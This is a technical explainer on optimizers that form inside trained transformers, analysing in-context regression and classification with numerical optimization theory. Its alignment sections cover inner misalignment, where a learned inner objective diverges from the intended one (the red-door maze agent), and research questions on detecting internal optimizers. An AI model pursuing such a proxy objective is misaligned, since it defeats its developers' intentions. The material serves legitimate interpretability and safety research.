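# Optimizers that form inside trained transformers, studied with numerical optimization theory

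## Background: in-context learning, optimization and optimizers inside networks

An internal optimizer, or mesa-optimizer, is an optimization algorithm that a neural network learns during training and runs whenever it processes an input. Most of the evidence for such algorithms comes from transformers, the architecture behind today's large language models. A transformer trained only to predict can end up fitting a small model to the examples in its input and using that model to make its prediction. It does this in one forward pass (one run of the input through the layers), without changing any weights. Researchers have mostly studied this on linear regression, a simple problem whose algorithms numerical analysts understand very well. They can therefore compare a trained network with solvers whose behaviour they can calculate in advance.

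### In-context learning and its test bed

In-context learning means improving predictions from examples in the input, without changing the network's weights. For example, if a prompt lists the French words "maison" and "chat" with their English translations and ends with "chien", GPT-3, a language model that OpenAI released in 2020, continues with "dog". But GPT-3's training data included plenty of French and English, so the model may have learned something from the prompt, or may only have used it to identify which of its many known tasks to perform.

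Garg, Tsipras and colleagues (2022), in *What Can Transformers Learn In-Context?*, got around the ambiguity by training transformers from scratch on a problem with a known best answer. Each prompt is a list of $k$ pairs $(x_i, y_i)$ that all follow the same rule,

$$y_i = w \cdot x_i .$$

A query follows the pairs. It is an input $x_{\text{query}}$ without its output, and the correct answer is $w \cdot x_{\text{query}}$. The inputs $x_i$ and the weight vector $w$ each consist of 20 numbers drawn from a standard normal distribution. Every prompt has a new $w$ that does not appear in it, so the network has to predict the answer from the pairs alone. The training loss is the squared error of the prediction, averaged over all positions in the prompt, so training rewards good answers after one example as well as after forty. The network was a 12-layer transformer of the GPT-2 family with 9.5 million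 parameters, trained for 500,000 steps with 64 prompts per step.

With 20 examples in 20 dimensions, the pairs determine $w$ exactly, and least squares makes no error. The transformer's error was 0.02 with 20 examples and 0.0006 with 40, on a scale where always answering zero scores about 1. Memorization can't explain errors this low. Training used 32 million weight vectors, and Garg and colleagues calculated that even the best-fitting of them would give an error of around 0.2 on a new prompt. They also trained a network on only 10,000 distinct vectors. Its error was about as low, although the best of those vectors would give an error of around 0.5.

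When a prompt contains fewer than 20 examples, infinitely many weight vectors fit the data. Least squares conventionally returns the shortest one, which is the part of $w$ that lies in the directions the examples cover. The gradient of the transformer's output with respect to the query pointed almost exactly along that vector. So the network's answers resemble those of a least-squares solver even when other solutions also fit the data. This resemblance doesn't show which algorithm the network uses, because many different procedures arrive at or near the least-squares answer.

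*Transformers Efficiently Perform In-Context Logistic Regression via Normalized Gradient Descent* (2026) credits Garg and colleagues with first formalizing the in-context learning capacity of transformers. Much of the later theory uses variations of their test bed, with other input distributions, noisy labels, or classification in place of regression.

### What a transformer layer computes

A transformer holds its input as a list of vectors, the tokens $e_1, \ldots, e_N$. In an attention layer, learned matrices turn each token into a query $q_j$, a key $k_j$ and a value $v_j$. The inner product of token $i$'s key with token $j$'s query determines how much of token $i$'s value flows to token $j$, and the layer adds the result to what was already there:

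$$e_j \leftarrow e_j + P \sum_i a_{ij}\, v_i .$$

Here $P$ is another learned matrix. The addition is the residual sum, which lets a stack of layers make successive corrections to a running state, much as an iterative solver does. In standard attention the coefficients $a_{ij}$ come from a softmax, which exponentiates the inner products $k_i \cdot q_j$ and rescales them to add up to one. Linear attention drops the softmax and sets $a_{ij} = k_i \cdot q_j$. The layer's output is then a polynomial of degree three in the tokens, which makes exact algebra possible. Real layers run several such operations ("heads") side by side and usually alternate with small feedforward networks that process each token separately. *Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent* (von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues, 2023) omits the softmax to prove that a single attention layer can carry out a gradient step.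 Language models generally keep the softmax, so results for linear attention may not carry over to them.

### Least squares, curvature and conditioning

Given $N$ examples, least squares chooses the weights that minimize

$$L(w) = \frac{1}{2N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} (w \cdot x_i - y_i)^2 .$$

Ridge regression adds a penalty $\tfrac{\lambda}{2}\|w\|^2$ on large weights. The penalty makes the solution unique when examples are scarce and less sensitive to noise in the labels, but also pulls it towards zero. With $A = \frac{1}{N}\sum x_i x_i^{\mathsf T}$ and $b = \frac{1}{N}\sum y_i x_i$, the ridge solution is $(A + \lambda I)^{-1} b$. Setting $\lambda$ to zero gives ordinary least squares whenever $A$ has an inverse.

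Gradient descent reaches the least-squares answer without inverting anything. It starts from a guess, often zero, and repeatedly takes a small step against the gradient of the loss:

$$w \leftarrow w - \eta\,(A w - b),$$

where $\eta$ is the step size. How well this goes depends on curvature, meaning how sharply the loss bends in each direction. For least squares the curvatures are the eigenvalues of $A$. Along a direction with curvature $c$, each step multiplies the remaining error by $1 - \eta c$. The iteration therefore diverges unless $\eta$ stays below $2/c_{\max}$, so the most sharply curved direction puts a ceiling on the step size for all of them, and the flattest direction has to make do with it. The condition number $\kappa = c_{\max}/c_{\min}$ measures the mismatch. As the tutorial *Why Momentum Really Works* derives, the best fixed step size shrinks the error by a factor of

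$$\frac{\kappa - 1}{\kappa + 1}$$

per step in the slowest directions. With $\kappa = 2$ that factor is one third, and seven steps cut the error a thousandfold. With $\kappa = 100$ the factor is 0.98 and the same reduction takes about 345 steps. For a transformer this is a serious matter, since the number of layers limits how many steps can follow one another in a forward pass.

In a long, narrow valley with steep sides and a floor that slopes very gently towards its lowest point, the steepest way down from one side points across the valley and hardly along it. A large step in that direction lands on the opposite slope, while a step small enough to avoid this makes almost no progress along the floor. *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (2026) describes the resulting path as a zig-zag.

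Such valleys appear even in the simple setup of Garg and colleagues. Their input distribution is the same in every direction, but a prompt contains only a finite sample from it. Forty random examples in 20 dimensions typically give a condition number of a few tens, and 20 examples usually give a far larger one.

A preconditioner is a matrix $P$ (unrelated to the attention matrix of the same letter) that multiplies the gradient before the step:

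$$w \leftarrow w - \eta\, P\,(A w - b).$$

The preconditioner $P$ rescales the directions so that the valley becomes more like a round bowl. The ideal choice is $P = A^{-1}$, which reaches the minimum in one step with $\eta = 1$. But finding $A^{-1}$ is about as much work as solving the original problem, so practical methods use approximations. Even a rough approximation can greatly reduce the number of steps.

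Stopping gradient descent early has much the same effect as a ridge penalty, as *Why Momentum Really Works* points out. In a direction with curvature $c$, ridge regression retains a fraction $c/(c+\lambda)$ of the least-squares solution, while $t$ gradient steps from zero retain $1 - (1 - \eta c)^t$. For small enough step sizes, both fractions are close to one where the curvature is large and close to zero where it is small. Someone who sees only an unknown solver's predictions could therefore easily mistake a few gradient steps on an unpenalized loss for a full solution of a penalized one.

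### Two optimizers and two objectives

The regression experiments may involve two optimizers. The base optimizer, usually some form of stochastic gradient descent, runs only during training and adjusts the network's weights over millions of prompts to reduce the training loss. An internal optimizer, if there is one, works within a single prompt. It adjusts a temporary estimate of $w$, which exists only in the network's activations, to reduce an inner objective, which is some measure of misfit on that prompt's examples.

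The distinction goes back to *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019), which coined "mesa-optimizer" as a counterpart to "meta-optimizer". The paper defines an optimizer as a system that internally searches a space of possible outputs, plans or similar for those that score high on an objective function explicitly represented inside the system. Producing good results is not enough to meet this definition. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle, but it is not an optimizer because it doesn't search for anything; its human designer did the optimizing. The paper calls the inner objective the "mesa-objective" and distinguishes it from the behavioral objective, which is the goal an ideal observer would infer from the system's behavior. Researchers disagree about whether a few gradient steps on a temporary $w$ count as search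 in this sense.

Why would training produce an optimizer at all, when it could produce a set of ready-made responses? Hubinger and colleagues offer a toy model. Suppose the environment has $N$ kinds of instance, each needing a completely different response, and the base optimizer has a total budget of optimization $P$. It can spend $f(x)$ of this on building an algorithm that does an amount $x$ of optimization by itself at run time, and spread the rest over the $N$ ready-made responses. Each instance then benefits from

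$$\frac{P - f(x)}{N} + x .$$

As $N$ grows, the first term shrinks but the second does not. They acknowledge that the model rests on questionable simplifications, but in-context regression fits it unusually well. Each prompt has a new random $w$, which makes $N$ practically infinite, so storing responses helps very little, while computing them at run time helps a lot.

In 2019, Hubinger and colleagues expected mesa-optimization mainly in systems more advanced than those that existed then, and thought that inducing it in a current system would probably require an artificial set-up. Regression prompts later proved to be such a set-up. In *Uncovering mesa-optimization algorithms in Transformers*, von Oswald, Schlegel and colleagues (2023) then moved closer to language modelling by training transformers to predict the next element of synthetic sequences. They used Hubinger's term "mesa-optimization"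 for the gradient-based procedure they found inside the transformers, to distinguish it from the base optimization, which the experimenter controls directly.

### Why the inner objective matters for alignment

The inner objective is whatever objective happened to give good results in training, not one that someone wrote down, and it can differ from the intended objective when conditions change. Hubinger and colleagues give the example of an agent that is rewarded in training for reaching doors in mazes where all the doors are red. An agent that aims for doors and an agent that aims for red things would do equally well there. In a maze with blue doors and red objects, the second agent would competently navigate to the red objects instead of the doors. They call this gap between the training objective and the inner one the problem of inner alignment. Outer alignment concerns whether the training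 objective captures what the programmers wanted. They also worry that a system might run a powerful optimizer that its programmers never meant to build, whatever that optimizer's objective.

The red door example has a harmless counterpart in toy regression problems. Suppose an internal optimizer solves ridge regression, with a penalty that training has tuned to the label noise and the typical length of the weight vectors. On the training distribution, the penalty improves predictions. On prompts whose true $w$ is ten times longer, it shrinks the predictions too far towards zero. The solver still minimizes its inner objective, but its predictions are worse than they need to be. Good performance in training therefore isn't enough to determine what a solver minimizes.

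*Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* (2024) warns that, until in-context learning is better understood, developers will struggle to predict how a prompt may change a deployed language model's behaviour, including whether it will get around safeguards. The review describes two competing explanations, one that in-context learning retrieves and combines patterns the model learned in training, and the other that it is mesa-optimization. The review finds overwhelming evidence that transformers can solve simple supervised tasks by mesa-optimization, but considers it unclear whether training on language also produces mesa-optimization. It also notes that researchers disagree about which algorithm the transformer implements, even for linear regression.

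The research agenda of the Alignment Project, run by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, covers both the mechanism and the objective. In *Learning Theory*, the part of the agenda on how training shapes behaviour, AISI asks researchers to "validate or falsify" several proposed mechanisms of in-context learning, including gradient descent in the forward pass. AISI also lists questions on which it knows of no prior work, including whether researchers could reconstruct potential inner objectives from the history of checkpoints (saved copies of the weights), gradients and training data. It also asks how little a developer could log during training and still detect an internal optimizer afterwards.

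### What a numerical analyst would ask

Numerical analysts test an undocumented solver by giving it problems with known answers and examining its errors. Noisy or scarce examples help identify what it minimizes, because plain and penalized least squares then give different answers. Analysts also measure how fast the solver converges and how much a large condition number $\kappa$ slows it down. Plain gradient descent needs a number of steps roughly proportional to $\kappa$, so a method that needs far fewer must be using some information about curvature. They then check the solver's final precision. An error of 0.0006 where exact least squares would have none may come from too few steps, or from arithmetic that the network carries out only approximately. Finally, they determine which inputs these results hold for. A textbook solver comes with a theorem that states its conditions, but a trained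 network can be expected in advance to work only on inputs that resemble its training prompts.

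## How the network turns its context into a training set and a loss

A least-squares solver needs a list of inputs and their targets. The prompts of Garg and colleagues have this form, but in most sequences, such as ordinary text, nothing marks which tokens are inputs and which are targets. Von Oswald and colleagues found that in a transformer trained only to predict the next element, the first layers copy neighbouring elements into the same token, and that each copied pair then serves as one training example for a regression problem.

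### Sequences with a changing rule

Their sequences come from simulated dynamical systems, in which a fixed rule turns the state at one moment into the state at the next. A state $h_t$ evolves, and the transformer receives only an observation $s_t$ of it:

$$h_{t+1} = W f(h_t) + \text{noise}, \qquad s_t = C h_t + \text{noise}.$$

In the simplest version, $f$ leaves its input unchanged and $C$ is the identity, so the transformer receives the whole state. In the partially observed version, $C$ maps a state of 15 numbers to an observation of 5. In the nonlinear version, $f$ is a small neural network. $W$ is a random orthogonal matrix, which rotates or reflects the state without changing its length.

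Every sequence has a new $W$, so the transformer has to infer $W$ from the sequence. As a control, von Oswald and colleagues trained networks on sequences that all shared one $W$. These networks predicted well almost from the first element, and a single linear attention layer easily beat a gradient step. Their weights and activations showed little or no sign of an internal optimizer. The networks had apparently stored $W$ in their weights, as one would expect from Hubinger's toy model when there is only one kind of instance.

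### Binding tokens into examples

To fit a rule $s_{t+1} = \Phi s_t$ by gradient descent, a layer needs the product of each target with its input. In linear attention, each term of the sum takes its key and value from the same token. The input and its target therefore have to be in the same token, but the raw sequence puts them in neighbouring tokens. Token binding solves this by having an early attention layer copy $s_{t-1}$ into the token that already holds $s_t$.

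After binding, the network has $t-1$ examples at position $t$, namely $(s_1, s_2), (s_2, s_3), \ldots, (s_{t-1}, s_t)$. The inner loss is the squared error on these examples:

$$L_t(\Phi) = \sum_{t'=1}^{t-1} \tfrac{1}{2}\,\| s_{t'+1} - \Phi s_{t'} \|^2 .$$

The matrix $\Phi$ is the network's temporary estimate of $W$, and the prediction for the next element is $\Phi s_t$. With Gaussian noise, minimizing $L_t$ gives the maximum-likelihood estimate of $W$. Adding a ridge term $\tfrac{\lambda}{2}\|\Phi\|^2$ gives the most probable estimate under a Gaussian prior on the entries of $\Phi$. Each position has its own loss, so a sequence of 50 elements contains dozens of overlapping regression problems. The attention layers work on all of them in parallel.

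The evidence for binding comes from seven-layer softmax transformers that received only the plain observations. At position 50, a linear probe could read observation 49 almost perfectly from the output of the first attention layer. In the fully observed task, the probe's error rose quickly for older observations. Averaged over 2,048 sequences, the first layer attended strongly to the current and previous positions and almost nowhere else. This pattern didn't depend on the content of the sequence, as one would expect of a copying operation. The first layer's output was also most sensitive to changes in those two positions.

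Binding neighbouring tokens together seems to affect which algorithm the trained network uses. *How do Transformers perform In-Context Autoregressive Learning?* (2024) analysed linear transformers on sequences that follow $s_{t+1} = W s_t$, under the restrictive assumption that the matrices of different sequences commute. When the tokens already contained their neighbours, the trained network estimated $W$ with one gradient step on an inner objective. With plain tokens, it instead used a geometric relation between tokens, which the positional encoding made possible. For noisy linear systems, *In-Context Learning of Linear Dynamical Systems with Transformers* (2025) proves an error bound for a class of deep linear transformers. The bound concerns what such networks can represent and does not establish what they learn in training.

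### Partial observation and nonlinear systems

In the partially observed task, the five numbers in $s_t$ don't determine the 15-dimensional state, so no rule that uses only $s_t$ can predict $s_{t+1}$ well. Similarly, a single photograph of a thrown ball shows where it is but not how fast it is moving, and a second photograph supplies the speed.

Joining several observations into one long vector gets around this. Let $z_t$ consist of the last $k$ observations, each with $n_s$ numbers, and let the state have $n_h$ numbers. Without noise, every observation in $z_t$ is a linear function of the state $k-1$ steps ago, so $z_t = O_k h_{t-k+1}$ for some matrix $O_k$. If

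$$k\, n_s \ge n_h ,$$

one can normally recover that state from $z_t$, move it one step forward and compute the next window:

$$z_{t+1} = O_k W O_k^{+} z_t ,$$

where $O_k^{+}$ is the pseudoinverse of $O_k$. The rule from one window to the next is therefore linear again, and the network can estimate it by least squares without ever learning $W$ or $C$ separately. Von Oswald and colleagues show that with Gaussian noise the best prediction is still a linear function of the window.

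With 5 observed numbers and 15 hidden ones, three observations are enough when there is no noise. The trained transformers copied more than three into a single token. Probes on the first layer at position 50 could recover observations 46 to 49 with low error. Extra observations can help average out noise, and networks with wider tokens copied more of them.

Nonlinear systems need another kind of preparation. If $s_{t+1} = W f(s_t)$, neighbouring observations are related nonlinearly, but $s_{t+1}$ is still linear in $f(s_t)$, so a network that computes $f$, or features close to it, can still use least squares. The feedforward layers (MLPs) are well placed to compute these features. Linear probes could read $f(s_t)$ from the outputs of early MLP layers, and their accuracy improved during training. The network then binds these features instead of the raw observations. It learns the features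 slowly, in its weights, and estimates $W$ anew in each context.

As a further check, von Oswald and colleagues ran an explicit least-squares optimizer on the true features and, in the partially observed task, on windows of past observations. Its prediction error closely followed that of the trained transformers.

### False pairs and the early rise in error

Overlapping pairs suit a dynamical system, where each observation is the target for the previous one and the input for the next, but not an ordinary regression prompt. Von Oswald and colleagues gave the trained transformers regression prompts of the form $x_1, y_1, x_2, y_2, \ldots, x_n, y_n$, with $y_i = W x_i$ and independent inputs $x_i$. The transformers had not been trained on such prompts. Their error still fell as the number of examples grew, but it stayed well above what linear regression can achieve.

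The copying layer explains the gap. It binds every consecutive pair, so besides the $n$ true pairs $(x_i, y_i)$, the internal training set contains $n-1$ false pairs $(y_i, x_{i+1})$, whose inputs and targets are unrelated.

In unpenalized least squares, the true pairs pull $\Phi$ towards $W$ and the false pairs pull it towards zero. Because $W$ only rotates or reflects, the $y_i$ are spread out just like the $x_i$, so with many examples the two pulls are equally strong and $\Phi$ approaches $W/2$. The predictions are then half as long as they should be, and their squared error levels off at a quarter of the error of always predicting zero.

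False pairs also explain early ascent, in which the error rises briefly before it falls. With few examples, least squares can fit the false pairs almost exactly, which adds random errors to the prediction. As examples accumulate, the unrelated targets average out. An ordinary least-squares program given the same mixture of true and false pairs showed the same early rise, so the effect is not specific to transformers. Putting a specially trained separator token between the examples considerably lowered the transformer's error, which also fits this explanation.

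Large language models also show early ascent, and Lin and Lee (2024) explain it differently in *Dual Operating Modes of In-Context Learning*. They model the training data as groups of related tasks. For example, one group might contain lines with slopes and inputs near $+1$, and another might contain lines with slopes and inputs near $-1$. In their analysis of an ideal predictor, a few examples mainly change the probability it assigns to each group, while many examples refine its estimate of the task itself. A few misleading examples can therefore make it retrieve the wrong skill, which raises the error until there are enough examples to learn the right one.

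Neither account can replace the other. The training systems of von Oswald and colleagues have random rules that form no groups, so there is no wrong group to retrieve. The ideal predictor of Lin and Lee has the correct pairing of inputs and labels, so it forms no false pairs. Both causes could affect a language model, but prompts for language models often have line breaks or other separators between examples, which may already prevent some false pairs. Changing only the separators would help distinguish the two explanations.

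### Least squares or retrieval?

Copying the previous token is also the first half of an induction head, a two-layer circuit that earlier work identified as the source of in-context learning in shallow transformers. If "Marie Curie" has appeared in a text, an induction head can continue a second "Marie" with "Curie". Its second layer compares the current token with earlier ones and outputs a weighted average of what followed them:

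$$\hat{s}_{t+1} = \sum_{t'=1}^{t-1} s_{t'+1}\, \operatorname{softmax}(\beta\, s_{t'} \cdot s_t).$$

When $\beta$ is large, nearly all the weight falls on the best match. The evidence for binding fits this account and least squares equally well, because both require the same first layer. The two accounts differ in what the later layers do with the pairs.

Varying the number of dimensions distinguishes retrieval from least squares. Retrieval works if some earlier vector lies close to the current one, which rarely happens in high dimensions. Suppose the vectors point in random directions, have equal length, and number four times the dimension. In 4 dimensions, the best of 16 earlier vectors typically has a cosine of about 0.8 with the current one, and copying what followed it gives a squared error of about 0.4 times the target's squared length. In 60 dimensions, the best of 240 has a cosine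 of only about 0.36, and the error is about 1.3 times the target's squared length, which is worse than answering zero. Least squares doesn't need a close match. With four examples per dimension and no noise, it finds $W$ exactly in both cases.

Von Oswald and colleagues found the same pattern in their own sequences. Even when they tuned $\beta$ separately for each dimension, retrieval got worse as the dimension grew, while the error of regularized least squares hardly changed. Retrieval could still do well in high dimensions if the network first mapped its inputs into a space where similar cases lie close together, but it is hard to see what such a mapping would be for random linear systems.

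They also tested the later layers directly. Picking out a single match requires a strongly nonlinear softmax, whereas the constructions for least squares use linear attention. In trained softmax transformers, they replaced one softmax layer with a linear attention layer trained to reproduce its outputs. In high dimensions, this made little difference from the second layer onwards. Replacing the first layer did much more damage, as expected if it copies tokens, since sharp copying needs the softmax. This is stronger evidence than the probes because it changes the network and measures the effect on its predictions. But they replaced only one layer at a time, and small errors might add up if linear layers replaced all the later ones together. The replacements were also less accurate in low dimensions, so the later layers may be doing something closer to retrieval there.

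Why would a softmax layer behave linearly at all? Boursier and Boyer (2025), in *Softmax as Linear Attention in the Large-Prompt Regime*, give a theoretical reason. Suppose the tokens are independent draws from a Gaussian distribution with mean zero and covariance $\Gamma$. Weighting the draws by $\exp(k \cdot q)$, as softmax attention does, shifts the mean of the distribution but leaves its shape unchanged, and the shift is linear in the query. For a query token $z$ and an infinitely long prompt, the layer's output is exactly

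$$V \Gamma K^{\mathsf T} Q\, z ,$$

where $Q$, $K$ and $V$ are the query, key and value matrices. Linear attention, averaged over the prompt, gives the same result. For finite prompts, they prove that the difference shrinks as the prompt gets longer, at a rate that depends on the dimension and the weights.

In the replacement experiment, von Oswald and colleagues kept the context four times as long as the dimension, so their 60-dimensional sequences were also 15 times as long as their 4-dimensional ones. Some of the improvement they report for higher dimensions may come from the extra length. The theorem doesn't settle this, because it assumes independent tokens, and successive states of a dynamical system are not independent.

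### Classification with softmax attention

Squared error suits continuous quantities, but language models predict one token from a fixed vocabulary, which is a classification problem. The usual loss for classification is cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the correct class. Dragutinović, Saxe and Singh (2025), in *Softmax > Linear*, studied in-context classification with a single attention layer. Each prompt has its own five random class vectors, which are not given to the layer. The prompt contains 100 points on a sphere, each labelled with the class whose vector is closest.

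Suppose that an internal model scores the classes by $W^{\mathsf T} x$ and starts from $W = 0$, so that all classes look equally likely. After one gradient step on the cross-entropy of the $n$ examples, the class scores for the query are

$$\frac{\eta}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} y_i \,(x_i \cdot x_{\text{query}}),$$

apart from a constant that is the same for all classes and has no effect. Here $y_i$ is a vector with a one for the correct class and zeros elsewhere. Each example thus votes for its own class, with a strength given by its inner product with the query. Linear attention can compute this sum. Softmax attention replaces the inner products with

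$$\frac{\exp(\beta\, x_i \cdot x_{\text{query}})}{\sum_j \exp(\beta\, x_j \cdot x_{\text{query}})} .$$

For vectors of length one, the numerator is a Gaussian function of the distance between example and query, up to a constant factor. This kind of similarity function is called a kernel, and using it in place of the inner product amounts to gradient descent in a much richer space of features. The denominator acts as a variable step size. The step is smaller when many examples lie close to the query, which makes sense because crowded regions often contain several classes.

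On 512 test prompts in five dimensions, the trained linear layer nearly matched the loss and confidence of one ordinary gradient step, and the trained softmax layer nearly matched those of one kernel step. In ten dimensions the softmax match was slightly worse, perhaps because training had not finished. Some softmax layers reversed the usual strategy by attending to the examples farthest from the query and ruling out their classes.

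Dragutinović and colleagues also tested the two advantages of softmax attention separately. When they fixed the kernel width at an unsuitable value, the variable step size helped little. With a well-chosen width and a constant step size, a kernel step was about as accurate as the full softmax layer but had a higher loss, because its predictions were less confident where high confidence was justified.

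When the network had an MLP and was trained on a limited number of sets of class vectors, its ability to learn new classes from context depended on the number of sets. With 2 sets, the network memorized them immediately. With 16, in-context learning appeared and then faded as memorization took over, and with 512 or more it lasted much longer. The pattern resembles the control with a single shared $W$.

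These matches are limited evidence about the inner loss. The softmax formula is the same kind of weighted average that an induction head computes, so with one layer, "retrieval" and "one kernel gradient step" can describe the same calculation. A single step from zero also can't distinguish cross-entropy from squared error, because both give the same class scores up to a constant. Telling losses apart requires several steps or a nonzero starting point.

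*Transformers Efficiently Perform In-Context Logistic Regression via Normalized Gradient Descent* provides both. Labels are $+1$ or $-1$, each example enters as $z_i = y_i x_i$, and a separate token holds the current weight vector $\theta$. The inner loss is

$$L(\theta) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} e^{-\theta \cdot z_i} ,$$

an exponential loss that belongs to the same family as the logistic one. Dividing its gradient by the loss gives a softmax:

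$$-\frac{\nabla L(\theta)}{L(\theta)} = \sum_{i=1}^{n} z_i \,\operatorname{softmax}(-\theta \cdot z_i) .$$

One softmax attention head can compute this sum exactly, giving the most weight to the examples that $\theta$ currently classifies worst. The residual connection then adds a multiple of the sum to $\theta$, so a stack of $\ell$ layers takes $\ell$ steps of normalized gradient descent. The right-hand side is also the negative gradient of $\log L$, so one could equally call the procedure plain gradient descent on $\log L$, which ranks all weight vectors in the same order as $L$.

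The paper then trains one layer to imitate a single step of plain, unnormalized gradient descent, and proves that the layer learns the normalized step instead. It takes this as a sign that transformers can discover algorithms that differ from their teacher's. But the difference during training is small. With many examples and a random starting point, $L(\theta)$ is nearly the same for every prompt, so the two steps differ by an almost constant factor, which the layer's learned step size compensates for. Softmax weights also always sum to one, which makes a normalized step natural for the layer to learn. The two algorithms behave differently only over many steps, when the loss becomes small and plain gradient descent slows down.

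That difference becomes clearer when the trained layer is applied repeatedly. On prompts with Gaussian, Laplace and uniform inputs whose correlations differ from those in training, the repeated layer stayed very close to normalized gradient descent and consistently beat plain gradient descent. In theory, its weight vector turns towards the maximum-margin solution, the boundary farthest from the nearest examples. The remaining gap shrinks in proportion to $1/\ell$, whereas the known rate for plain gradient descent is roughly $1/\log \ell$.

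Both classification studies give the network tokens that already combine an input with its label. They therefore test the inner loss and the update step, but not whether a network would build its own training set for classification as it does for dynamical systems.

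## How one attention layer takes a preconditioned gradient step

If each token contains an input and its target, one linear attention layer can take a gradient step on the inner loss. *Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent* (von Oswald et al.) shows this by giving the weights explicitly. Later work studied which weights minimize the training loss and whether training finds them. When inputs vary more in some directions than in others, the layer that minimizes the training loss takes a preconditioned step, and the preconditioner depends on the training distribution, not on the prompt.

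### Gradient descent written as attention

At $w = 0$, the gradient of the least-squares loss on $n$ examples is $-\frac{1}{n}\sum_i y_i x_i$, so one step of size $\eta$ leads to

$$w_1 = \frac{\eta}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} y_i x_i , \qquad w_1 \cdot x_{\text{query}} = \frac{\eta}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} y_i \,(x_i \cdot x_{\text{query}}) .$$

The second formula is linear attention. The key of example $i$ is its input $x_i$, the value is its label $y_i$, the query is $x_{\text{query}}$, and the output matrix multiplies the sum by $\eta/n$. The layer adds up the labels, each weighted by the dot product of its key with the query, so it doesn't need to compute $w_1$.

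For instance, the weights $w = (2, 1)$ fit the two examples $x_1 = (1, 0)$ with $y_1 = 2$ and $x_2 = (0, 1)$ with $y_2 = 1$, so the correct answer for the query $(1, 1)$ is 3. Both inputs have an inner product of 1 with the query, so the layer outputs $\frac{\eta}{2}(2 + 1) = 1.5\,\eta$. This is 1.5 with a step size of $\eta = 1$ and the correct 3 with $\eta = 2$.

These examples are convenient because the inputs are perpendicular and equally long, which makes the curvature the same in both directions. If the second example is $x_2 = (1, 1)$ with $y_2 = 3$ instead, $w = (2, 1)$ still fits, but one step gives $w_1 = \frac{\eta}{2}(5, 3)$. This doesn't point in the direction of $(2, 1)$, so no step size gives the right answer for every query. Multiplying the gradient by the inverse of $A = \frac{1}{n}\sum x_i x_i^{\mathsf T}$ would give $(2, 1)$ in one step.

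The construction of von Oswald and colleagues differs from this description by a sign. The value of an example is $-y_i$, and the layer updates all the tokens, not only the query. Each label therefore becomes

$$y_j \leftarrow y_j - w_1 \cdot x_j ,$$

which is the part of the label that the new weights don't yet explain. The query's label slot starts at zero and ends at minus the prediction, so a change of sign at the output gives the answer. Since the examples now carry their residuals, a second identical layer takes the second gradient step. In the first example with $\eta = 1$, the labels 2 and 1 shrink to 1 and 0.5. The next layer adds $\frac{1}{2}(1 + 0.5) = 0.75$ to the prediction, which rises from 1.5 to 2.25. Every further layer halves the remaining error. For this to work, only the examples may supply keys and values, because the query's slot holds a prediction and not a label.

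To test whether training produces such a layer, von Oswald and colleagues trained single linear attention layers on random regression problems with ten examples in ten dimensions. They compared these with the constructed layer, whose step size they had tuned on 10,000 problems. The trained and constructed layers had the same loss. On new problems, their predictions agreed almost perfectly, and so did the gradients of those predictions with respect to the query.

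Different algorithms might still agree on all of this, so they compared the weights as well. The weights affect the output only through two matrix products, one combining keys with queries and the other combining values with the output matrix. Multiplying one product by a number and dividing the other by it doesn't change the output. Once rescaled, the trained products matched the construction, and a layer that averaged the two sets of weights had the same loss as either. The trained layer also behaved like gradient descent on inputs of a different size.

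Applying the trained layer repeatedly made the predictions diverge, as did repeating the tuned gradient step. When von Oswald and colleagues scaled the updates by 0.75, both reduced the loss steadily for 50 steps. A likely reason for the divergence is that the largest curvature for ten random examples in ten dimensions is often about three times the average. The best step size for a single update is then close to the stability limit $2/c_{\max}$, and for some prompts above it.

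A single softmax head could not match gradient descent on these problems. For small inner products, the softmax weight of example $i$ is roughly proportional to $1 + k_i \cdot q$, and the 1 adds the average label to the prediction for every query. Two heads whose scores have opposite signs can remove this offset by subtraction, because $(1 + k_i \cdot q) - (1 - k_i \cdot q)$ leaves only the linear part. If the inputs average to zero, the average label tends to zero as the prompt gets longer, which agrees with the long-prompt theorem of Boursier and Boyer.

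When inputs and labels arrive in separate tokens, the transformer uses one layer to combine each input with its label. Von Oswald and colleagues trained a two-layer network on such prompts, and it reached the loss of one gradient step rather than two.

### The best single layer

In these experiments the inputs varied equally in every direction, so one step size could work for all of them. *Transformers learn to implement preconditioned gradient descent for in-context learning* (Ahn, Cheng and colleagues, 2023) derives the best linear attention layer for inputs with unequal variances. The inputs are Gaussian with covariance $\Sigma$, whose eigenvalues are $\lambda_1, \ldots, \lambda_d$. The true weights $w$ are standard normal, and the labels contain no noise.

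The product of the key and query matrices can apply a symmetric matrix $P$ to the query before the layer compares it with the examples. The prediction is then

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} y_i \; x_i \cdot (P\, x_{\text{query}}) ,$$

which is one gradient step from zero with preconditioner $P$. Ahn and colleagues prove that a layer of this form is a global minimum of the training loss among all possible weights of the layer. The best $P$ has the same eigenvectors as $\Sigma$, and its eigenvalues are

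$$a_i = \frac{1}{\frac{n+1}{n}\lambda_i + \frac{1}{n}\sum_k \lambda_k} .$$

One can see where the formula comes from by working in the directions of the eigenvectors. The step leaves a weight error of $w - PAw$. Averaged over true weights, examples and queries, the squared error of the prediction is a sum over directions:

$$\sum_i \lambda_i \left[\, 1 - 2 a_i \lambda_i + a_i^2 \left( \lambda_i^2 + \frac{\lambda_i^2 + \lambda_i \sum_k \lambda_k}{n} \right) \right] .$$

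The 1 in the bracket is the error of always answering zero. The second term is the reduction in error from moving towards the solution, and the third is the error added by moving too far. The fraction with $n$ in the denominator arises because the curvature matrix $A$ of a single prompt fluctuates around $\Sigma$. Setting the derivative with respect to $a_i$ to zero gives the formula of Ahn and colleagues.

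The preconditioner thus both evens out the curvature and regularizes the step. With very many examples, $a_i$ approaches $1/\lambda_i$, so $P$ approaches the inverse covariance, which evens out the curvature. With fewer examples, the terms of order $1/n$ make the step smaller, and $\frac{1}{n}\sum_k \lambda_k$ appears in the denominator where a ridge penalty would. This regularization protects against prompts whose curvature happens to be larger than average, rather than against label noise, since the labels are noise-free. Unlike ridge regression, which inverts each prompt's own $A + \lambda I$, the layer uses the same $P$ for all prompts.

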